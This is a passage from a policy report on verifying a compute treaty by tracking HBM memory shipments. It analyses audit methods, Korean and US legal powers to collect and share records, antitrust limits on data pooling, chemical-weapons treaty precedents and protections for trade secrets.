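Auditors could check the amount of DRAM and HBM a factory declared against the number of wafers it started. However, the volume of ordinary DRAM would make a small discrepancy hard to detect. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT alone to reach 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and a discrepancy of a thousand wafers would be only about 0.3 percent of that. The treaty body would need separate figures for wafers that went through the extra steps required for HBM.

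Those steps need equipment that ordinary DRAM lines do not have, mostly machines that make the vertical connections through each die by etching holes, filling them with metal and grinding the wafer down to expose the metal. This equipment limits HBM output so closely that the industry now uses it to measure HBM capacity. If the machines had run for many more hours than the declared output required, their logs would show it. The factory could alter the logs, but the equipment makers would still have records of the machines, spare parts and service visits they had sold.

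A factory may find it particularly hard to do without service visits. Hanmi, a Korean company, was for years SK hynix's only supplier of the machines that bond the layers together. In April 2025 it withdrew its service staff during a dispute. Patel and colleagues judged that without them, SK hynix would within months, or even weeks, have been unable to ship its most important products. An undeclared production line would probably need similar help, and the technicians would know where it was.

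Every stack also has a base die, a logic chip at the bottom that connects the memory to the processor. The number of base dies used should therefore equal the number of stacks the factory attempted. If another company made the base dies, its shipments would give the treaty body a count that the memory maker did not control.

### When a government helps to falsify the records

A government could falsify customs records, give a false buyer genuine company papers, or stop inspectors from visiting a factory. No published study appears to examine how these methods would work with memory records. Their success would depend largely on how many countries the memory passed through on its way into an accelerator.

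| Foreign record | What it could contradict | Where it would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Customs entries and packaging receipts | An export missing from the host country's records | The stacks never leave the country |
| Orders and payments by foreign designers | A false buyer or quantity | The buyer is a domestic company |
| Equipment sales and service visits | Understated production | The factory uses domestic equipment |
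| Base-die shipments | An understated number of stacks | The maker produces its own base dies |
| Examination of accelerators sold abroad | A false claim about whose memory they contain | The accelerators stay in the country |

Suppose South Korea helped one of its companies hide 100,000 memory stacks sent to Taiwan. The packaging site and Taiwanese customs would still have records of the stacks' arrival, unless people there helped with the concealment. If a site in Korea packaged the stacks for a Korean buyer instead, those records would not exist. But the buyer would still need processors, and if TSMC made them, Taiwan's export data should show the processors leaving for Korea.

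Higher prices can look like higher output in customs data, as in company accounts, so the treaty body should compare quantities. The value of world memory exports reached a record in April 2026, while the volume was about the same as a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026).

Inspecting finished products could provide evidence beyond what governments supply. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910Cs and found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The memory was an older generation, so Huawei could have obtained it before the export ban. To prove a treaty breach, inspectors would also need the date of sale, which they might trace through the lot or serial numbers of the memory stacks.

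Governments sometimes investigate intermediaries on their own territory. In June 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors searched the regional headquarters of the American server maker Supermicro, one of its distributors and a third company over the alleged resale of Nvidia servers to China, according to Focus Taiwan. Supermicro says it is working with the authorities. But Supermicro is a foreign company, and a government might be slower to search a domestic one.

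The hardest case would be a country that made the memory and processors, packaged them and used the accelerators, all within its own borders. Hardly any foreign company would have records of the individual stacks. The treaty body would have to rely on equipment imports, inspections and people willing to talk, and it should not claim to know the country's total to within a few percent.

### What the three makers' records leave out

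Even complete and honest records from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would not cover Chinese-made HBM, and forecasts of how much there will be vary widely. For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, while Freed and colleagues forecast 7 million "dies" from all Chinese makers but treat each die as a whole stack in their calculations. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker, will supply Huawei with enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, or 960,000 stacks at four per accelerator. The records would also miss accelerators without HBM. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output, and these probably use a cheaper, slower kind of DRAM. The gap could also grow as memory makers convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. According to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses, CXMT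 will devote 8.6 percent of its DRAM wafer capacity to HBM in 2026 and 20 percent in 2028, when it would process 100,000 HBM wafers a month. A treaty would therefore need declarations from Chinese memory makers, reports on converted production lines and a definition of "accelerator" that does not depend on HBM.

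## What Korean and US law would allow

Officials in Seoul and Washington can already see some of the records in the model declaration. But no law in either country appears to make SK hynix, Samsung and Micron send those records to an international body every month, so a treaty would need new legislation in both. US law gives officials broad powers to collect the data but few clear ways to pass it on. Korean law is strictest about technology, and those rules mostly don't cover customers' names or numbers of stacks.

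### Korea's technology-protection laws

A Korean memory maker's lawyers would probably start with the Industrial Technology Protection Act, which limits what companies can send abroad. It protects methods and technological information designated by a government agency, according to *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The strictest rules cover national core technologies, whose leak abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. The trade ministry lists these in a public notice, which covered 75 technologies in 13 fields before a 2024 amendment, according to asialaw. The semiconductor entries include ways of designing, making and stacking advanced DRAM.

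Most of the model declaration would probably fall outside the Act. The buyer, delivery address and arrival date of a batch of 9,600 stacks are commercial facts that don't explain how to make anything. The Act's definition does extend to information needed for the "dissemination" of products, which might include sales, but an agency would still have to designate the information, and the ministry's list consists of technologies. Yield figures and test-machine logs are much more likely to be covered, because an expert could learn from them how well a process works.

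A document's purpose doesn't reliably show whether the Act covers it. In 2018 a trade ministry panel found that workplace safety reports from Samsung's chip plants contained national core technology. A company can ask the minister for a ruling, and under amendments passed in December 2024 the authorities can also require one, according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*. More companies have sought assessments since the Act became stricter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Both Technology "Exports" and "Leakage" Now Go Through Law Firms*. SK hynix and Samsung could get a ruling on a sample declaration before a treaty took effect.

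Audits would be harder. Companies that hold national core technology must set up protected areas, control entry and take other precautions, such as checking belongings at the door. If government research money helped develop the technology, they need the minister's approval before transferring it abroad. Otherwise they must report the transfer in advance, and the minister can stop it on security grounds. If an auditor copied test logs at Icheon and took them to the treaty body's headquarters, SK hynix might have exported core technology. The Act refers to exports to "a foreign corporation, etc.", which leaves it unclear whether an international organisation counts. Auditors could avoid the problem by reading the logs at the factory and taking away only the number of stacks.

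The Act also lets Korean public bodies disclose information on national core technology only if doing so is unlikely to harm security or the economy. Even then, within 20 days of the application, they must ask interested parties for their views, get the minister's consent and refer the case to a committee of up to 25 members, including one nominated by an intelligence agency. The ministry could hardly do this for every monthly declaration, which is another reason to keep yield and test data out of the form.

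In April 2025 the South Korean government also planned to raise the maximum fine for leaking national core technology from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.3 million), according to Bloominglobal's *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025). The same proposal would extend criminal liability from people who intend a leak to people who merely know about it. An employee who filed a declaration with a foreign body would know where it was going, so good intentions might be no defence if it contained core technology. The treaty's implementing law should therefore explicitly protect employees who file as required.

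Korea has a newer law for strategic industries, with heavier penalties. According to Chambers' *Korea Implements New Act on Special Measures for Strengthening and Protecting Competitiveness*, its main prohibitions cover people who obtain strategic technology by theft or fraud, and people who break a duty of confidentiality to enrich themselves or harm the owner. Neither prohibition describes a company filing its own shipment list. However, one memory process can fall into several legal categories, and the Korean law firm Shin & Kim says the export rules differ between them. A company would have to check any technical attachment to the list against each category.

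### Korean trade secrets, export permits and treaties

Korea's trade secret law, the Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act, covers business as well as technical information if it is valuable, not public and managed as a secret. A list of how many HBM4 stacks each customer buys easily qualifies. The law gives officials no general power to collect such a list, but it does not stop a company from disclosing its own secrets.

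Some of the secrets in a memory maker's records belong to its customers. A chip designer, for example, may have told SK hynix about an unannounced accelerator under a confidentiality agreement. Such agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, so a legal duty to file would protect the maker much better than a non-binding request from its government.

Under Korea's Foreign Trade Act, exporters need permits for listed strategic goods, and the trade ministry can ask for reports and inspect documents. Officials must keep exporters' business secrets confidential unless the exporter agrees to disclosure. But Korea's list largely follows international export-control agreements, and US limits on HBM do not automatically add HBM to it. The ministry could therefore have detailed files on some HBM exports and none on others. Korean customs has an export declaration for every shipment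 abroad, but it too must keep companies' information confidential.

A treaty could change domestic law more directly in Korea than in the United States. Under Article 6 of the Korean constitution, a properly concluded and promulgated treaty has the same effect as a domestic law. Article 60 requires the National Assembly's consent for treaties that restrict sovereignty or concern legislative matters, and a compute treaty would probably do both. If the text clearly required memory makers to file shipment lists, a Korean court could apply that duty as law and might let it prevail over older, more general confidentiality rules. Korea would still need a statute to punish companies that refused. The treaty would probably also leave each member to set its own forms, deadlines and rules on inspectors' rights of entry.

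### What US officials can collect

The main US law on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1761 lets officials demand and inspect the books and records of anyone subject to the Act. Part 762 of the export regulations specifies which records companies must keep, including contracts, invoices, correspondence and financial records.

Companies generally have to keep these records for five years, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) lists that period among its current requirements. The one-off declaration of past shipments should go back at least to 2022, but under these rules alone, a maker could start discarding records of late 2022 shipments in late 2027. Governments serious about a treaty could ask the makers to preserve their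 old records now, before agreeing on a text.

#### Memory made in Korea

The record-keeping duties apply to a Korean shipment only if US export rules cover it. The United States claims jurisdiction over some foreign-made goods through its foreign direct product rules, which cover items made with US technology, software or tools. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, these rules apply to particular combinations of products, destinations and users. They cover restricted Korean HBM on its way to China. They may not cover the same HBM if an American designer buys it and has it packaged in Taiwan, although such shipments make up most of the count.

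The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could try to extend the rules. The Export Control Reform Act lists fulfilling "declared international obligations" among the purposes of export controls, so BIS would have a good argument for collecting HBM data under a treaty. It has also applied licensing rules worldwide to certain processors. But South Korea might object if the United States claimed authority over every sale by a Korean company to a Taiwanese packaging site, and a treaty that depended on that claim would look less like an agreement between equals.

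US officials could get many of the invoices more easily from the makers' American subsidiaries. SK hynix names SK hynix America, in San Jose, as its agent for accepting legal papers. SK hynix's US subsidiaries made most of its sales in early 2026, so their invoices would list many of the buyers. But the subsidiaries may not have the factory's lot records or the packaging site's delivery receipts.

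#### Surveys under the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require reports and inspect records, including for studies of the industries that support national defence. When the Commerce Department asked chip companies to submit data voluntarily in 2021, section 705 was the compulsory alternative. In a section 705 survey, the government could ask Micron and the Korean makers' US subsidiaries for almost everything in the model declaration, but getting records from the parent companies in Korea might take a long legal dispute.

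When a company asks for confidentiality, officials cannot publish or disclose its survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of national defence. The president could conceivably decide this once, in an emergency, but such a decision would be an awkward basis for sending data to a treaty body every month. Much of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it. A survey would therefore be more useful for reconstructing past shipments than for permanent monitoring.

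#### Passing the records on

Three US laws deal with what officials can do with the data once they have it, and they are easy to confuse.

The Export Control Reform Act requires officials to withhold licence applications, required reports and similar information from the public, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. This keeps a company's rivals from reading its reports. The Act does not make clear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security could share them with a treaty body in confidence.

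Under part 743 of its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects reports on certain exports for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 states that coordinate export controls. Exporters must also keep supporting records. This is only a partial precedent, because members exchange aggregate figures on these goods. It does not show that BIS could send a treaty body the names of Micron's customers.

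The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' confidential business information unless the disclosure is "authorized by law". An employee who breaks it can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation counts as such authorization only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. BIS could not simply announce that it would share the data, so Congress should provide the authority. The Act covers only people who work for the US government, so the treaty would need its own penalties for inspectors who leaked.

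The US Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government documents, but its fourth exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A competitor who asked BIS for Samsung's shipment list would probably get nothing. The exemption does not determine whether BIS may send the list abroad, and it would not apply to copies held by the treaty body.

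### The January 2025 rule on chip factories

In a neighbouring part of the supply chain, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories that make advanced logic chips to report on some of their customers. BIS was responding to cases in which designers might misstate a chip's performance, have it made at an ordinary factory and divert it to China.

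The rule works through a presumption. If a factory or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre processor. That means a licence requirement for every destination. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025) describes three ways to overcome the presumption:

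- A designer that BIS has approved, or that meets its conditions for "authorized" status, confirms that the chip is below the limits.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed places, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Little else in the rule concerns memory.

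The factories file the customer reports within 30 days of the end of each quarter, while packaging companies only have to confirm technical facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting requirements for "front-end fabricators" producing "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits"* (2025) requires each report to include the designer's name, address and contact person, the product names and model numbers, and the quantity sold. The factory must also attach a vetting form, which covers whether the customer is a legitimate business, whether it appears on US screening lists, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much.

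These fields closely match those in the model declaration, with processors in place of stacks. But the quantities would not add up to a useful count, because factories do not have to report sales to approved designers. The initial list of 33 approved companies includes Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, which together use most of the world's HBM. The reports therefore cover newer and less familiar customers. That makes sense for a rule about diversion, but a treaty body would also need reports on sales to the large, respectable buyers.

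Memory makers do not have to file these reports for their HBM. Micron is on the list of approved designers and Samsung is on the list of approved packaging companies, while SK hynix is on neither. BIS says it chose the factories because there are few of them and they can help verify the much larger number of designers and packaging companies. The same reasoning applies to the three memory makers. BIS also acknowledges that contracts can prevent a factory from examining a customer's confidential design files, and memory makers may have similar agreements.

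#### Present status

The rule is still in force, but BIS has delayed one part of it. Designers in the United States, Taiwan and other eligible countries can count as authorized without applying for approval. That arrangement was due to end on 13 April 2026, but in April BIS extended it to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer will have to apply, and its authorized status will last only 180 days from its application. The vetting form was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*.

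The reports will probably cover fewer customers in 2027 unless BIS changes the rule again, because approved designers will drop out of them and designers that do not apply will lose the status that puts them in the reports. A treaty could use the same form and filing process, but it should drop the exemption for approved designers, require monthly reports and authorise BIS to share them.

### Why the three makers cannot pool their data

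The makers would run a serious antitrust risk if they merged their lists to give the treaty body a single file. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and plaintiffs often use exchanges of information between rivals as evidence of such agreements. The DRAM industry also has a long history of litigation. This table combines accounts from Freedom Bunker's *Hawks Flying In Formation* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices* and LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026).

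| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| US criminal cases over a cartel from 1998 to 2002 | Samsung paid a $300 million fine and Hynix $185 million; Micron received immunity for reporting the cartel |
| Civil suit filed in 2002 | $345 million settlement in 2006 |
| Civil suits over prices from 2016 to 2018 | A court dismissed the buyers' case in 2020, and an appeals court agreed in 2022 |
| Class action filed on 25 June 2026 | A judge refused to dismiss it on 14 November 2026 |

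The fines in the criminal cases totaled $731 million, and some executives went to prison, according to TweakTown's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron are being sued*. The companies' lawyers would have these cases in mind if someone proposed a shared database of HBM shipments.

#### The 2026 class action

The new case concerns ordinary DRAM. Seventeen consumers and small businesses allege that the three makers have conspired since October 2022 to restrict its supply, partly by jointly moving capacity to HBM. Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed* reports that the companies call the suit a "repackaged version" of the one that failed in 2022. Judge Noël Wise disagreed, but she has not found that anyone broke the law. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) reports that the makers must answer the complaint by 7 December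 and that the first case management conference is on 12 January 2027.

The plaintiffs allege that in January 2026 all three companies began asking customers nearly identical vetting questions. LitNews reports that the judge considered this strong support for an inference of conspiracy. Governments enforcing a treaty would also want the makers to ask customers the same questions, about who they are and what they will do with the memory. If the makers wrote those questions together, plaintiffs could use that as another argument for conspiracy. If a regulation prescribed the questions, as the January 2025 rule does for chip factories, the companies would have an innocent explanation for asking the same ones.

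She also declined to rely on the companies' meetings at industry conferences. Under the 2022 appeals decision, such meetings are very weak evidence unless the plaintiffs can identify what information the companies exchanged, and a merged shipment list would show exactly what they exchanged.

The case could help a treaty by preserving records. Companies in US litigation generally have to keep relevant evidence, and the allegations cover the move to HBM and the long-term contracts that came with it, so some records from 2022 onwards may survive beyond the usual five years. But lawyers in the case could demand documents that a maker had prepared for the treaty body, which would discourage makers from explaining missing stacks frankly. Congress solved a similar problem for the census by protecting companies' copies of their census reports from legal process. It could protect treaty declarations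 the same way and leave the original invoices available to the courts.

#### Korea's rule on information exchange

Korea's competition law is more specific about exchanges of data. Since December 2021, the Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act has explicitly covered agreements between competitors to exchange information where the exchange substantially restricts competition. The Act lists prices and output, and its decree adds costs, shipments, stocks, sales volumes and terms of trade. The two parts of the model declaration, shipments and stocks, are both on the decree's list. The law can also presume an agreement if competitors' prices move together and they have exchanged the information needed to make that happen.

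None of this prevents each company from reporting separately to a government. The Korean Act exempts legitimate conduct under other laws, so a clear duty to file would help here too. In the United States, section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for certain government-approved voluntary agreements. It might cover a trial programme before a treaty existed, though a court would probably expect close official supervision.

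#### What the treaty body could publish

Even totals could reveal too much in an industry with three sellers. Suppose the treaty body announced that the makers had shipped 80 million stacks in a year. If SK hynix had shipped 40 million, it would know that Samsung and Micron had shipped the other 40 million between them. Totals for each customer would reveal more. If a designer received a total of 6 million stacks from two makers, either maker could subtract its own deliveries to find out how many the other had sold.

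Until US antitrust agencies withdrew it in 2023, industries used the agencies' guidance as a rough safe harbour for sharing data. The guidance required an independent party to collect the data, the data to be at least three months old, and each published figure to combine at least five companies, none with more than a quarter of the total. The three HBM makers could not have met that test, because there are fewer than five of them and SK hynix and Samsung each have more than a quarter of the market.

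The treaty body should therefore never send one maker another maker's figures or comparisons based on them. If Samsung's list conflicts with a packaging site's receipts, the auditors should ask Samsung about its own waybills and need not mention SK hynix. Published totals could be annual, rounded and delayed by at least a year.

### How chemical weapons laws solve the same problems

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to collect sensitive information from private companies and admit foreign inspectors to the companies' plants. Korea passed a law to implement the convention in 1996, before it took effect. The law requires companies that make, use or trade the listed chemicals to report to the government, and provides for international inspections.

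The United States took longer to apply the chemical convention to its industry. The convention took effect in April 1997, Congress passed its implementing act in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued the regulations for industry at the end of 1999. Many treaties have no direct force in US courts until Congress passes such an act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A similar delay of more than two and a half years under a compute treaty would let the makers ship a very large amount of HBM before the first American declaration.

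The US act deals with confidentiality much more clearly than the export laws do. It exempts companies' confidential information from public-records requests but expressly allows the government to share it with the convention's secretariat and other members under the convention's rules. BIS, which collects the industry declarations, therefore does not have to argue about whether the transfer is legal. Companies can also seek damages from the US government if an international inspector wrongly discloses their secrets, which gives the government a financial reason to care about the secretariat's security.

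Officials first ask the company to consent to an inspection. If it refuses, they need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. A challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The president can refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and samples cannot leave the United States for analysis.

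A compute treaty should not copy the security exception. If the United States could keep inspectors out of Micron's plants on security grounds, South Korea would want the same right for Icheon, and China would want it for CXMT. Copying the ban on exporting samples would matter less, because auditors can count most memory stacks without taking any away.

The chemical laws also leave some gaps. For ordinary industrial chemicals, the convention's secretariat mostly receives national trade totals, so the laws never had to authorise a monthly list of each company's customers. A compute treaty's implementing law would have to:

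- require every maker, distributor and packaging site to file, and make parent companies responsible for records at their foreign subsidiaries
- authorise transfers to the treaty body despite the trade secret, export-control and technology-protection laws, and despite confidentiality agreements with customers
- let auditors read technical logs at the factory without treating their visit as an export of technology
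- extend the five-year limit on record-keeping and preserve older shipment records
- protect companies from antitrust claims for filing as the law requires, but not for exchanging the information among themselves
- punish false declarations and leaks, including leaks by the treaty body's staff.

US chip companies have already accepted part of the first item in another context. In its comments on the January 2025 rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that a US parent is ultimately responsible for the checks at its wholly owned foreign subsidiaries, and that those subsidiaries should share the parent's approved status. The same reasoning would support making Micron responsible for its records in Asia.

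### Plants in other countries

Micron's plants in Taiwan, Japan and Singapore would still have to follow local law. Japan and Singapore control exports of strategic technology, so technical logs might need a permit even if shipment lists did not. Since 2022, Taiwan's National Security Act has given extra protection to trade secrets involving "national core key technologies", and the official list includes some advanced packaging. The Act could restrict what auditors take away from TSMC's sites as well as Micron's.

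China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether a treaty body would count as one, but CXMT would probably not take the risk without Beijing's permission. The rule could also affect records at SK hynix's ordinary DRAM plant in Wuxi. China, Japan and Singapore belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and have laws implementing it that they could adapt for a compute treaty, but Taiwan is not a member.

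### Existing powers, law by law

This table covers the laws as they would apply without a treaty. The last row is a model only, because it applies to chemicals.

| Law | Records officials can compel | From whom | Who may see them | Transfer to a treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: Industrial Technology Protection Act | Information needed for rulings and export decisions | Holders of protected technology | The ministry, its committee and other agencies involved | Needs approval or a prior report for core technology; customer and volume data mostly fall outside the Act |
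| Korea: strategic industries law | No clear power over shipment lists | Holders of strategic technology | Officials handling technology approvals | Restricts technology; provides no route for customer data |
| Korea: trade secret law | None | Not applicable | Anyone the owner allows | The owner can send its own secrets, but may need consent for its customers' |
| Korea: Foreign Trade Act | Permit files and export documents for listed goods | Exporters | Officials bound by confidentiality | Needs the company's consent or a new law |
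| US: Export Control Reform Act and part 762 | Contracts, invoices, correspondence and financial records | Companies in transactions that US rules cover | BIS, other enforcement agencies and Congress | No clear general route for company-level data |
| US: January 2025 rule | Customer names, chip models and quarterly quantities | Factories making advanced logic chips | As for the Export Control Reform Act | As for the Export Control Reform Act |
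| US: Defense Production Act, section 705 | Business records needed for an industry study | Companies within US jurisdiction | Officials working on the study | Confidential answers need a presidential decision |
| US: Trade Secrets Act | None | Not applicable | Officials acting within the law | Needs authority from Congress |
| US: freedom-of-information exemption | None | Not applicable | Lets agencies keep the records from the public | Neither permits nor prevents it |
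| US: Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act | Declarations and supporting records | Chemical companies | US agencies, Congress and the secretariat | Expressly allowed |

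## Protecting trade secrets and gaining the companies' cooperation

In September 2021, when a chip shortage was idling car factories, the US Commerce Department asked chip companies around the world for data on customers, sales and inventory. Samsung and SK hynix both replied but withheld information about their customers. The request covered all kinds of chips, not just HBM, but it is probably the closest thing to a test of how the memory makers would respond to a treaty body.

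### The 2021 data request

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) contains 13 questions for companies that supply chips and 13 for companies that buy them. For the products with the largest backlog of orders, the bureau asked each supplier to list its top three customers and estimate each one's share of sales. It also asked for sales for the past month, manufacturing and packaging locations, days of stock, and the method the supplier used to divide its output when it could not meet demand. It asked buyers about their purchases, their stock, and suppliers' failures to deliver what they had promised.

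The bureau questioned both buyers and sellers, so it could in principle have compared their answers, as a treaty body would. But the answers would have been too rough for counting chips. The form asked for percentages and days of stock instead of quantities, and officials expected it to take only about four hours to complete, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*.

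The bureau also contradicted itself about confidentiality. It let companies file a confidential version and a public one, and in one part of the supporting statement it promised to protect confidential business information. In another part, it offered "no assurances of confidentiality" and warned that everything would be open to public review. A lawyer who read both parts would have had good reason to advise a client to leave out its customers' names.

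Replying was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the department had "other tools in our tool box" if companies did not respond, according to The Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021). On the day of the deadline, 8 November, she repeated a threat to use the Defense Production Act, Bloomberg reported. This table shows what four companies left out:

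| Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Customer information | Its contracts did not allow disclosure |
| SK hynix | Some customer data | Keeping its customers' trust |
| TSMC | Customer-specific information | None reported |
| Tower Semiconductor | Details of its backlog, products and past month's sales | Non-disclosure agreements with customers |

Samsung and SK hynix also kept sensitive details of sales and inventory to a minimum. Micron filed before the deadline, but the press reports do not describe what it left out.

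The Commerce Department accepted a compromise on customer names. Cho reported in *US Commerce Secretary* that companies could group their sales by industry, such as cars, phones and computers. This suited a survey meant to find which industries were short of chips, but it would be of little use for counting accelerators, because nearly all HBM would fall into the same group.

In January 2022 the US Department of Commerce published totals, medians and general findings from more than 150 responses. *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reported that the median buyer's stock of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the survey showed no evidence of hoarding. Outsiders could judge her claim only from the published figures, and hoarding by a single company would barely change a median.

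Raimondo also said that "in a few instances" the department had not got what it needed and would approach those companies one by one (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). It had not yet compelled any company to comply, though she repeated that it could. She declined to say which companies had complied, so outsiders cannot tell whether Samsung or SK hynix later supplied any names in private.

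A treaty body that relied on voluntary reports would probably also get plenty of general information but few customer names, which are what it most needs from the records. The episode is weaker evidence of how the companies would respond to a law, because a voluntary request gave them no legal excuse for breaking their promises to customers.

### Secrecy clauses in supply contracts

Memory makers do not ordinarily publish the confidentiality clauses in their supply contracts, but such clauses are fairly standard across industries. They cover prices, quantities, forecasts and product plans, and sometimes the existence of the contract. They usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but only if the supplier warns the customer beforehand and reveals no more than it has to. In 2021 the law did not require disclosure, so that exception would probably not have helped Samsung. Samsung's explanation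 is believable, although it was also convenient for a company that did not want to share the data.

A national statute that required monthly declarations would solve most of this problem. It should let a maker give each customer one standing notice, so that the maker would not have to notify customers separately about hundreds of shipments a month. A contract between a Korean maker and an American designer might be subject to New York law, and a New York court might not accept a Korean statute as an excuse for breaching the contract, so the United States would need a matching law to protect the maker there.

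Governments could also give the industry a standard clause for new contracts that permits disclosure to the treaty body. The clause would not be enough alone, because a five-year agreement signed without it in 2026 would last until 2031. Samsung could add it sooner during its yearly contract reviews. Packaging companies and carriers have their own agreements with designers, so they would need the same clause and legal protection.

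### What a leak would cost

A rival with a stolen shipment list could use it to estimate accelerator production, as the treaty body does. If AMD learned that memory makers had delivered 4 million stacks for an unannounced Nvidia accelerator that uses eight, it would know that Nvidia was preparing to build about 500,000 of them. Accelerators usually go on sale at least eight weeks after their memory goes into the package, so AMD would have about two months to change its own prices or launch date.

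An investor could use the list to predict Nvidia's sales before Nvidia reported them. In 2021 the Korean companies had the related problem of answering the Commerce Department without breaking the rules on what listed companies disclose and when. A treaty body would at least have to stop its staff from trading shares in the companies they monitored.

Disclosing allocation records could damage a maker's relations with its customers. If two designers each asked for 10 million stacks and one received 8 million and the other 5 million, the second would learn from the records that the maker had favoured its competitor. It might demand better treatment or complain to politicians. SK hynix tells investors that interested parties have already tried to draw officials' attention to perceived imbalances in memory supply, and that this could lead to new rules on how it prices or allocates its products.

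If Google found that Amazon was paying $380 for a memory stack that cost Google $420, it could argue for the same price, which would save it $200 million on an order of 5 million stacks. Stock figures would affect negotiations too. A memory maker could raise prices more easily if it knew that a chip designer had only two weeks of memory left, and the designer could refuse more easily if it knew that the maker's warehouse was full. The material balance cannot work without stock figures, so leaving prices out of the declaration would protect only part of the companies' bargaining position.

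In 2021 a Korean ministry source told Reuters that a leak of all the information Washington wanted would undermine competition and make it very easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another, according to eeNews Analog. The source was an interested party, but the examples above suggest that the concern was reasonable. The damage would depend heavily on the age of the data. Shipment records from 2023 would reveal little about a product due in 2027, but volumes promised for 2028 would be valuable to a competitor today.

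### Ways to limit access

Most ways of hiding this information from rivals also hide something from auditors.

| Method | What it hides | Which check is lost |
|---|---|---|
| National totals | Customers, delivery addresses and, in some cases, makers | Separate balances for each buyer and site; notice of new buyers |
| Coded customer names | Buyers' identities, from anyone without the key | Looking up buyers in company registers and on sanctions lists |
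| Neutral collector | Individual companies' figures, from the treaty body | The treaty body's own matching of records |
| Reading rooms | Everything except what auditors note down | Monthly comparison by computer |
| Confidentiality rules like the chemical convention's | Sensitive declarations, from the public and most staff | None for authorised staff, but other members can check only what they receive |
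| Cryptographic commitments | Each record, until an audit | Totals, new buyers and anything else in unopened records |

#### Totals and codes

Reporting only national totals would protect customers' secrets better than the makers'. Of the three companies, only Micron makes HBM in Japan, so a Japanese total would be Micron's own figure. South Korea's total would cover only two companies, so each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. But the treaty body would lose almost all the detail it needs. It could see that Korea had sent more stacks to Taiwan than Taiwan had received, but it would not know which designer to ask about the difference.

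A code doesn't hide a customer's identity if other information reveals it. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia was the only buyer of HBM4, according to The Business Times' *Memory shortage to hit Nvidia China approvals, US lawmaker says*. Any customer code listed next to HBM4 in that month's shipment records would therefore have identified Nvidia.

The treaty body could use codes internally while keeping the names on file. A small unit would receive the named declarations and replace each name with a code before passing them to the analysts. If an analyst noticed that one customer's orders had doubled while its output stayed flat, the unit could look up the name and begin an inquiry. A thief who broke into the analysts' computers might still recognise the largest customers, but would find it harder to identify the small ones.

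#### A neutral collector

Chip companies already send monthly sales figures to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation. It publishes its members' combined sales by product type and region, without revealing any one company's figures. Its long history suggests that competitors will trust an intermediary with data that they would not give each other.

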